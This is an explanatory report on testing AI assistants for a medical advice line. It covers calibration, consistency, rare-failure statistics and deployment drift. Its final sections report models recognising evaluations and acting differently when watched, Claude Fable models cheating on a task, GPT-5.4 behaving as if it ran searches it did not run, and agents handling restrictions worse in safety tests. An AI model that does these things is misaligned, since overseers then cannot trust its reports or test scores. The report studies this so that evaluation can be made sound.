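
A company that reported only errors could advertise an assistant as perfectly safe even if it forwarded every call to a nurse. Needless referrals lengthen the queue for callers who do need a nurse, and a nurse who sees mostly sound advice may stop checking it carefully. A triage test therefore has to count over-triage as well as under-triage.

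To choose a policy, the company has to decide how many needless referrals it would accept to catch one more error. McKinney and colleagues recommend decision curve analysis for this kind of choice. Applied to referrals, and assuming that the nurse corrects every error she sees, it works like this:

net benefit = errors referred − needless referrals ÷ r

Here r is the number of needless referrals the company would accept to catch one error. If r is 20, referring doubtful calls is the best policy, with a net benefit of 80 − 120 ÷ 20 = 74, compared with 69.8 for referring at the slightest doubt and 55 for referring everyone. If r is 50, referring at the slightest doubt is best, with a net benefit of 84.9. If r is 100, referring everyone is best, with a net benefit of 91, and the company might as well connect callers directly to nurses.

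### Recent models

In September 2026, *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho) compared two systems on tests that included 1,373 exam questions and 915 difficult diagnostic cases. The researchers asked GPT-6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, to state a probability for each answer option. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, picks from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each, without generating text.

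| | Jev, exam | GPT-6 Sol, exam | Jev, diagnosis | GPT-6 Sol, diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 82.7% | 59.8% | 82.4% |
| ECE | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Share of answers with confidence of 0.9 or more | 52.9% | 93.2% | 17.3% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy on those answers | 93.4% | 85.9% | 75.9% | 91.1% |

A service that refers doubtful cases can set a different confidence threshold for each AI system, so comparing systems at a single threshold can be misleading. On the exam questions, GPT-6 Sol made 180 of its 237 errors with a confidence of at least 0.9, while Jev made only 48 of its 346 errors with that much confidence, so Jev looks safer at that threshold. With a higher threshold, however, GPT-6 Sol answered 52.8% of the questions and got 94.2% of those right, slightly better than Jev, which got 93.9% right when it answered 49.7%.

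GPT-6 Sol's confidence was inflated, but it still ranked the answers well enough to be useful. Inflation is fairly easy to correct. The company tests the system on cases with known answers, and if answers given with 99% confidence are right 94% of the time, it treats 99% as 94%. Poor ranking is much harder to fix. On the diagnostic cases, a right answer from Jev had only a 64.5% chance of carrying more confidence than a wrong one, compared with 50% for a coin toss. About one in four of the most confident sixth of its answers was wrong.

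Jev's ECE also rose from 0.063 on exam questions to 0.141 on questions about research abstracts. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that Testoni and Calixto found similar variation between specialties and question types in ten open models. Good calibration in cardiology is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in dermatology.

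### Questions that have no answer

The exam set in the Jev study contained 162 questions for which the right choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", including 100 about an organ that does not exist. GPT-6 Sol chose it on 8.6% of them and Jev on 10.5%. These questions account for about 148 of GPT-6 Sol's 237 errors. GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the other questions correctly, so much of its overconfidence came from a kind of question that ordinary exams do not include.

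Some of the errors are defensible. Jev answered "None of the above" 38 times out of 100, which is a reasonable reply to a question about an imaginary organ. But it picked a specific medical answer 52 times.

Neither system was warned that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier research on the same questions, such a warning raised GPT-4o's rate of choosing "I don't know" from 3.7% to about 50%. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that most models became more uncertain when they had an explicit option to abstain. The result thus depends heavily on the instructions, which is another reason to test the whole product.

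Instructions can also make a system ask for missing facts. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a framework called BODHI that raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%. A tester would also want to know how often the model asks questions when it already has the facts it needs, since needless questions waste callers' time.

Ordinary exam marking discourages abstention, because a wrong answer and a blank both score zero and a guess might be right. A tester can change this by deducting, say, three points for a wrong answer and awarding one for a right answer. With confidence p, answering then pays only if

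p − 3 × (1 − p) > 0, or p > 75%

*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) scored six models on 12 benchmarks with a rule that gives abstention a higher score than confident error. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best model scored 0.19 on its strongest benchmark, where its ordinary accuracy was 67.8%.

Systems that summarise documents can make uncertain statements sound definite, so a doctor's "possible pneumonia" might reach the next doctor as "pneumonia". *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three models by having them summarise or revise 1,200 clinical documents. Under ordinary instructions, all three preserved the original level of uncertainty less than half the time, and they turned roughly two in five of the statements they kept into definite claims. Stricter instructions helped only slightly.

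### Script concordance testing

Confidence should also change by the right amount as evidence arrives. Medical educators test this with the script concordance test. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and one new fact. The candidate rates the fact's effect from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change. Suppose a woman is suddenly short of breath and her doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. A long flight the day before makes a clot more likely, but being left-handed does not affect the likelihood.

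A panel of experts answers the same questions, and candidates earn partial credit for agreeing with a minority of the panel. An answer's score is usually the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, then +1 earns 1 point, +2 earns 0.5, a rating of 0 earns 0.17 and the negative ratings earn nothing. The experts would average 0.77 on this question, so 100% is not a realistic target.

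In a 2025 study in NEJM AI, Liam McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten models and compared the results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, o1-preview at 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.1%. Models matched or beat the students on several of the exams, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

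*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that about 30% of the questions contained an irrelevant fact, which the models treated as significant roughly 90% of the time. A telephone assistant with this flaw might change its advice because of something a caller mentioned in passing. Irrelevant blood results similarly affected ChatGPT Health's crisis-line banner.

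University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) adds that some recent improvements to AI reasoning made the overconfidence worse. The scores only partly support this. Three reasoning models scored lower than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, but the reasoning model o3 scored highest.

Like other tests scored against experts, this test penalises a system with better judgement than the panel. A candidate may also gain marks just by avoiding the ends of the scale. *Effects of two different instructional formats on scores and reliability*, a study from medical education, describes the evidence for the test's validity as still needing confirmation. The models McCoy tested are at least a year old, but a buyer can now run the questions on a current model, because *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a free suite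 of 30 medical benchmarks.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Stated confidence is the easiest kind to collect, since any chatbot will give a number on request. But the model generates that number the same way it generates any other text, and factors unrelated to accuracy can change it. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that three older models reported different levels of confidence depending on whether they were told to answer as an expert or a layperson, although their accuracy stayed the same. A company that tells its assistant to speak like an experienced nurse could therefore make it sound more confident without making it more accurate.

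Stated confidence can also be very inaccurate. In a drawing game described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an older version of Gemini recognised fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14.4.

Testers can instead ask the same question several times and treat agreement between the answers as a measure of the system's confidence. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* cites research in which consistent answers were more likely to be right. But a system can repeat the same mistake. In the orthopaedic study, Gemma 3 27B never changed an answer when Diniz and colleagues repeated 75 questions, yet it had the worst calibration of any model tested. They had set it to vary its answers as little as possible, so its consistency was almost no evidence of its knowledge. In a variant of this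 method, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) asked models to reconsider their answers and recorded whether they kept them. This variant would suit the telephone assistant, because callers often ask "are you sure?"

A third source is the probability that a language model calculates for each possible next piece of text. When the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter is a natural measure of confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were well calibrated on questions like this. Confidence is harder to measure when the model gives advice in full sentences, because the probability is split between phrasings that mean the same thing, such as "call an ambulance" and "dial 999". Developers don't always share these probabilities. Diniz and colleagues used stated confidence because some of the models they tested did not provide output probabilities, and the probabilities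 that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho requested from GPT-6 Sol were incomplete. Jev returns probabilities directly, but they were 6 to 14 percentage points too high on average, depending on the test.

None of the three can be trusted until it has been checked against cases with known answers. Conformal prediction uses such cases to turn a system's probabilities into a list of answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the telephone company has 500 past calls with known correct advice, and the assistant gave the correct advice a probability of at least 0.15 in 90% of them. On a new call, the company keeps every level of care to which the assistant gives a probability of at least 0.15. If only "stay at home" remains, the assistant can give that advice, but if "emergency department" also remains, it passes the call to a nurse.

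With a small adjustment for sample size, the list will include the right advice in at least 90% of new calls on average, if they resemble the old ones. This guarantee is an average over all calls, so the list could include the right advice for 95% of callers with colds but only half of those having a stroke. The company would have to check the dangerous conditions separately.

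## Consistency across repeated runs and the rate of rare failures

Suppose a telephone assistant gives the right medical advice in 95% of its test calls. It might advise the same caller well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, or it might fail the same 5% of callers every time. The 50 errors in every 1,000 calls might all be needless trips to a doctor, or five of them might be missed heart attacks. The average score would be the same in all these situations, so the company also has to measure how consistently the assistant handles the same call and how often it makes the worst errors.

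A tester checks consistency by repeating a case and controlling what changes.

| Form of consistency | What changes between repeats | What an inconsistent assistant might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Send a caller to hospital on one run and to bed on the next |
| Rewording | The words, but not the facts | Act on "breathless" but not on "can't get my wind" |
| Long conversations | How much is said, and whether the caller objects | Forget an allergy, or withdraw good advice under pressure |
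| User groups | The caller's language, age, sex or background | Give safer advice in English than in Polish |

### Repeated runs

A language model normally chooses each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely option, but its answers can still differ, partly because tiny rounding errors vary with how many other requests the computer is handling. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models of the time 500 questions based on real court cases. When asked exactly the same question more than once at temperature 0, the models sometimes changed their answer about which party should win.

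If each run succeeds 95% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Runs are independent if one failure doesn't make another more likely. Repeated runs of the same case usually aren't independent, because some cases are harder than others. At the extreme, an assistant always handles 95% of cases correctly and always fails the rest, so the chance that it succeeds in all ten runs of a randomly chosen case is 95%. The chance that it succeeds with ten different callers picked at random is 60%, whether or not runs of the same case are independent.

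The company needs to know which kind of failure it has, because the remedies differ. If failures are independent from run to run, it can run the assistant three times and take the majority answer, which raises accuracy on a yes-or-no question from 95% to 99.3%. If the same cases always fail, voting doesn't help, but the company can find those cases and send them to a nurse.

In *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), eleven models each completed 45 audit spreadsheets eight times, using the records of invented companies. The best model passed 69% of single runs. If it had had the same 69% chance of passing every run, regardless of task, it would have passed all eight runs on about 5% of the tasks. It did so on 44%, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. The average pass rate doesn't show this, because another model could also pass 69% of single runs yet fail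 every task at least once in eight attempts.

Results were much worse in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of 160 bookkeeping tasks. No model passed more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts, or more than 21.5% at least once. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric, and the median task has ten. The AI grader accepted 97.4% of the criteria that human experts said were met. If its mistakes were independent, it would pass a perfect answer to a ten-criterion task about 77% of the time, and eight perfect answers in a row about 12% of the time. Its mistakes probably cluster on awkward criteria, which would reduce the effect, but the grader may still cause some of the inconsistency.

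A model's average score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual cases change. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their authority, ran its full set of scenarios five times on five models. Single-run scores differed from the five-run average by only 3 percentage points on average. In a smaller check on 15 pairs of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same outcome in all five runs for 80% of the pairs, and Qwen 3.6 Plus for 93%. *SudoBench* reasonably treats single-run scores as good enough for comparing models, but a customer with one case has more reason to worry about the 20% of pairs where Sonnet's outcome changed between runs.

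Repeatability also depends partly on settings such as temperature. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), small models at a temperature of 0.1 gave the same answers at least 99% of the time over three repeats. The company therefore has to run its repeats at the settings callers will get.

A consistent system can still repeat the same mistake, and *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) describes models that do so however the question is worded. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to judge their own earlier output and checked whether they agreed with it. The models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. Ten models are too few to show that consistency causes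 mistakes, but the result is a good reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency alone.

### Ten runs in three languages

*Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models ten times at temperature 1 on 114 practice questions for the Swiss medical licensing exam. Professional translators had put the questions into German, French and Italian, the three languages in which students can sit the exam. Average accuracy ranged from 64% for Llama 3.3 to 87% for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

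The odds of a right answer in Italian were 0.64 times those in German, so a model that got 80% right in German would get about 72% right in Italian. Results in French were not clearly different from those in German. Because the questions were the same, the gap can't come from harder medical content, though a translation may be less clear than the original, and no students took the test for comparison. The models are now old, but the design is easy to copy for any service that answers callers in several languages.

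The ten runs could have shown how often each model changed its answer, but the published figures do not. Strasser and colleagues read Claude's low standard deviation of 0.34 as a sign of consistent performance. For answers scored 1 or 0, the standard deviation depends only on the accuracy:

standard deviation = √(0.87 × 0.13) ≈ 0.34

One model might get the same 80% of questions right in all ten runs, while another gets each question right in eight of the ten. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the standard deviation across all scores is 0.40 for both models, even though only the second model's scores vary between runs. Testers should instead count the questions that get the same answer in all ten runs.

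### Rewording and pressure

Bedi and colleagues changed the answer options in exam questions to see whether models knew the medicine. A test of rewording leaves the right answer alone and changes only how the facts arrive. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models a tidy and a messy version of the same cases. In one set of 40, the patient's account conflicted with the medical findings, as when a patient denies drinking but blood tests point to alcohol damage. These are the results for six of the models:

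| Model | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 34 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B with medical training | 14 | 14 | 6 | 6 |

GPT-5 abandoned 9 of its 33 correct answers (27%), compared with 2 of 34 for DeepSeek. GPT-5's total fell only from 33 to 29 because five wrong answers became right. Comparing the totals would therefore show a change of only four cases, although the verdict changed in 14.

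Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 gave way because its developers had trained it to be agreeable, but they did not test this. Their printed example also leaves unclear how much the conflict mattered. They describe the tidy versions as free of contradictions, but in that example the patient's claim conflicts with the symptoms in both versions, and the main change is from a clinician's summary to the patient's own words. The cases came from one hospital, an AI model did most of the marking, and newer versions of these models may behave differently.

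Extra medical training made the small Qwen model worse. It abandoned half of its correct answers in the conflicting cases. When patients described several complaints in everyday language, it abandoned 10 of 34 correct answers about which complaint was most urgent. The four large models each abandoned 2 of 39. Results from one small model don't show that medical training generally has this effect, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical text should repeat these tests afterwards.

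A flip rate, the share of correct answers that a model abandons, should be reported with the model's accuracy, because a model that starts with only two correct answers and keeps both has a flip rate of zero. Shen and colleagues give a similar warning about a compressed Qwen model, whose low flip rate they attribute to its inability to take in the facts. That explanation doesn't fit these 40 cases, because the compressed model was right both times in 36 of them.

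These tests put everything into one message, but a caller can argue. An early study, *Ask Again, Then Fail* (2023), challenged models' answers and found that they wavered most when asked leading questions, which suggest a wrong answer. To test the telephone assistant, an actor could reply to correct advice with "my wife says it's only indigestion", and testers could count how often the assistant backs down. In other calls the actor should add a new fact that does change the correct advice, because otherwise an assistant that never changes its advice would get a perfect score.

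Long conversations can cause problems even when the user doesn't argue with the system. In 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones led it to invent facts and give hostile replies. That system is no longer in use, but the company can test for milder versions of the problem by having the actor mention a blood-thinning drug in the first minute of some calls and the fifteenth minute of others, then ask which painkiller to take.

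### Differences between groups of users

A system can have a good average and still serve a minority of callers poorly. If 90% of callers get the right advice 97% of the time and the other 10% get it 77% of the time, the overall figure is still 95%. The company therefore has to report results for each group separately, with enough cases in each to tell a real difference from chance.

Paired cases are an efficient way to do this, because the tester changes only the patient's description and checks whether the answer changes. Shen and colleagues used 40 pairs and counted a pair as biased if the share of relevant facts the model identified differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two cases. GPT-5 had seven biased pairs and DeepSeek had four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

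The pairs may not isolate bias either. In the printed example, a 45-year-old male engineer has crushing chest pain for ten minutes, while a 68-year-old female cleaner complains about itchy feet, then mentions that her chest "felt a bit tight just now". A model that treats them differently may be responding to the vaguer chest symptom and the distracting complaint about itchy feet. A fair pair would give both patients the same words, and a separate test would vary how people speak.

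### Whether AI agents have become more reliable

The most systematic work on these questions is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It adapts ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people into twelve measures of reliability for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools.

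| Dimension | What the measures cover |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, the ability to tell successes from failures, and the Brier score |
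| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The measure of outcome consistency works on each task separately. If p is the share of runs that succeed, then

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because the measure is designed to reflect how consistent the outcomes are, regardless of whether they are good.

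Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Figures from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* partly support this. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, but the two scales are not comparable, so the narrower range does not by itself mean slower progress. Reliability has risen with accuracy, since all six agents with an accuracy above 65% have a reliability of at least 0.84 and none of the other nine exceeds 0.80.

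Much of that rise comes from predictability, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.84. The overall score measures predictability with the Brier score, which tends to improve when a model gets more answers right. The evidence of stagnation is stronger for consistency. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.61 on one set of tasks and 0.84 on the other. Their average is almost the same as the tracker's least accurate agent's score of 0.72. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem.

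The models also handled failing tools better than reworded instructions, which matters for a service whose users all phrase requests differently. The tests covered only two sets of tasks, and the newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't show conclusively how consistent the latest systems would be at professional work.

How much consistency a buyer needs depends on whether someone checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to an accountant who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

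### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose the company tests its assistant on 300 calls and finds no dangerous advice. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not turn up in 300 calls. If each call has a chance p of failing, the chance of n clean calls in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

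(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Independent cases, no failures | Failure rate that the test cannot rule out |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

On a line that takes 1,000 calls a day, ten callers a day would get dangerous advice if the failure rate were 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 calls without a failure, or 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. A single failure raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of calls, so the company would then need about 47,000 calls in total to support the same claim.

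The cases have to be independent, and repeated runs of one case are not. The test plan for the telephone assistant had 260 cases with three calls each, or 780 calls in total. A rough correction divides the number of calls by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of calls per case and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.8, the 780 calls are equivalent to about 780 ÷ 2.6 = 300 independent calls. The company could therefore rule out a failure rate of 1%, whereas 780 separate cases would let it rule out a rate of 0.4%.

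The bound also applies only to calls like those in the test. Reliability engineers define a failure rate for a stated pattern of use, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that general-purpose agents have no fixed pattern. The pattern is easier to define for a telephone health line, because the company can record what people call about. But testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and by the same rule, showing this would take three billion flight hours without one.

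### Weighting errors by severity

Failures differ enormously in how much harm they do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. One response is to give each error a weight for its severity and add up the weights. Rabanser and colleagues use 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity. Suppose that in 1,000 calls Assistant C makes 40 minor errors, while Assistant D makes five minor errors and five that could kill someone:

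Assistant C: 40 × 0.25 = 10
Assistant D: 5 × 0.25 + 5 × 1 = 6.25

D looks safer because these weights treat a potentially fatal error as only four times as bad as a minor one. If a potentially fatal error counts 100 and a minor error counts 1, C scores 40 and D scores 505. The company should publish its weights, have outsiders help choose them, and report both the total and the number of errors at each level. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

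### Testing the dangerous cases more often

If emergencies make up 2% of calls, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 60. The company can learn much more by choosing 1,500 emergencies and 1,500 other calls. If the assistant misses none of the 1,500 emergencies, the upper bound on its miss rate is 3 ÷ 1,500, or 0.2%. Since only 2% of calls are emergencies, at most about 1 call in 25,000 would end in a missed emergency. Supporting the same conclusion with random sampling would take about 75,000 calls.

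Targeting distorts the overall failure rate, however. Say the assistant gives dangerous advice in 30 of the 1,500 emergencies and 3 of the other 1,500 calls. The raw rate is 33 ÷ 3,000 = 1.1%, but emergencies are far more common in this test than on the line. Weighting each group by its share of real calls, as with the ChatGPT Health results, corrects this:

0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.2% ≈ 0.24%

The raw figure was more than four times too high. Correcting it requires knowing how common emergencies are and choosing test emergencies that resemble real ones. If the testers picked only the most confusing strokes and heart attacks, 2% would overstate the miss rate for emergencies in general, and the company would have to weight those cases too. Targeted testing can also miss dangers nobody thought to include, such as a harmless-looking rash that turns out to be sepsis.

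A random sample of ordinary use helps to find those. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took anonymised conversations that were broadly representative of recent use of an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to label the results for disallowed content. The telephone company could do the same with recorded calls, although rewriting only the last reply wouldn't show what the assistant would have asked earlier in the conversation. OpenAI warns that such estimates go out of date as people's use of the model changes, so the telephone company would have to repeat this with recent calls.

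## Whether the tested system is the one people use

Anyone who relies on a test done before release assumes that the system will behave the same way afterwards. If a telephone assistant handles 300 test calls without giving dangerous advice, the company can rule out a failure rate above 1% only for that version under the test conditions. The assumption can be wrong if the released product differs from the tested one, if something changes after release, or if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

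### Differences on the day of release

Companies often test an AI system in one software setup and serve customers from another. OpenAI has measured how much this difference can affect forecasts of a model's behavior. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it made such forecasts by having the new model rewrite the last reply in past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's forecasts for earlier models with what happened after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

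To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, so that both the model and the conversations matched real use. The largest errors mostly remained, so they came from the test setup. With a perfectly matched setup, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the software generating the test replies differed from the software serving users, and have since fixed this. The telephone company could check for the same problem by running the same cases through both its test setup and its public line.

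A test can also supply data that the product won't have. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies sepsis from hospital records. If the test records show that the patient later received antibiotics, the model can infer the diagnosis from the treatment, which it could not do at the bedside. They also suggest starting a fresh session for each case, so that earlier cases can't influence later answers. But if the telephone assistant remembers a caller's previous calls, the company also has to test it with that memory.

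The company cannot see some differences between the tested system and the one people use. MedTech Dive reports that medical device makers may build on another developer's model without knowing how it works, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed letting model developers send the agency information in confidence.

### Changes after release

The supplier may update the underlying model, and the company may edit its own instructions. Callers also change, for instance when a new virus spreads, and the knowledge that the advice depends on changes too.

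A product can therefore behave differently while the name of its model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred, and found that the rate for a typical kind varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed its instructions to the models and made other adjustments during those periods, so the variation doesn't show that the models themselves changed, though the cause makes little difference to a buyer.

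A company has three main safeguards against such changes. The first is version pinning, which means arranging for the supplier to keep providing the same version of the model.

| Safeguard | What it catches or prevents | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version pinning | The supplier's changes to the model | Changes to the company's own instructions and tools, to callers, and to medical knowledge |
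| Notice of updates | Announced changes, in time to test the new version before callers meet it | Changes that the supplier thinks too small to announce |
| Repeated testing | Any change that affects the test cases, announced or not | New kinds of call, and new guidelines that make the answer key wrong |

McKinney and colleagues recommend specifying a locked version for an evaluation. This helps users only if the company keeps using that version after testing. A locked version may also keep giving last year's answer after a tax rule changes, and a test with an old answer key would score that answer as correct.

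Repeated testing works best when the company reuses the same cases and compares the results case by case. Suppose the assistant gets 285 of 300 cases right at release and 275 six months later, and the company wants to know how often chance alone would produce such a drop. If the two tests used different cases, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. If they used the same cases, the company can see that 15 went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. Chance alone would make changes in either direction equally likely, and would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time.

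Reusing test cases is risky because suppliers may update models with data from users' activity, which can include test calls. The company should get the supplier to agree not to train on those calls and should replace some of the cases each time, or contamination will gradually raise the score. It also has to decide how often to test. If a line takes 1,000 calls a day, a harmful update the day after a monthly test could affect about 30,000 calls before the next test.

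It is often unclear who should do this work. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. These safeguards would then matter more, because more of the evidence would come from products already in use.

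### How often models recognise a test

People behave differently when they know someone is watching. In 2014 Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues reported that staff in a Canadian hospital used hand-cleaning dispensers about three times as often when they could see an auditor. Covert observation of doctors at work is meant to avoid this problem.

AI models can often tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seems to have relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. It also recognised about 99% of the records from two private tests that OpenAI had built. A model can therefore recognise a test even when the questions are kept secret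 to stop it from memorising the answers.

A broader comparison found that models recognise tests well but not perfectly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mixture of 413 test records and 333 records of real use. Given one random record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each did better than their predecessors, so current models may well do better still. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

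Both studies asked the models directly, so they measured what models can recognise when prompted. During an ordinary task, a model may not consider whether it is being tested. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned alignment testing in 26.8% of runs on one set of these tests, but never in the tests of coding, mathematics and other skills, which are closer to a professional exam. However, a model can detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal signals of six models and found that they differed between test prompts and real ones in all six.

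### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognizing a test matters only if it affects what the system does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes an estimate from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In 43% of the records from an automated audit, there were signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. An AI judge produced these figures by interpreting readings of internal signals, so they depend on how well it did this. The main complaint in the post is that the card includes little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a buyer cannot know whether to adjust a test score up or down.

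A system may behave better in a test than in real use, but it can also behave worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted their success rates substantially in opposite directions.

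The telephone assistant could fail a test in the same way. If it believed that a call about chest pain was a test of whether it refuses to act as a doctor, it might withhold advice that it would have given a real caller.

The finding that a bare announcement changes nothing is weaker than it looks. If a model has already recognised the test, announcing it adds no information, so the model would behave the same either way, even if recognition had a large effect.

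One newer model did behave differently when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task. It is compatible with the OpenAI result, because the added line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that the task was part of a benchmark.

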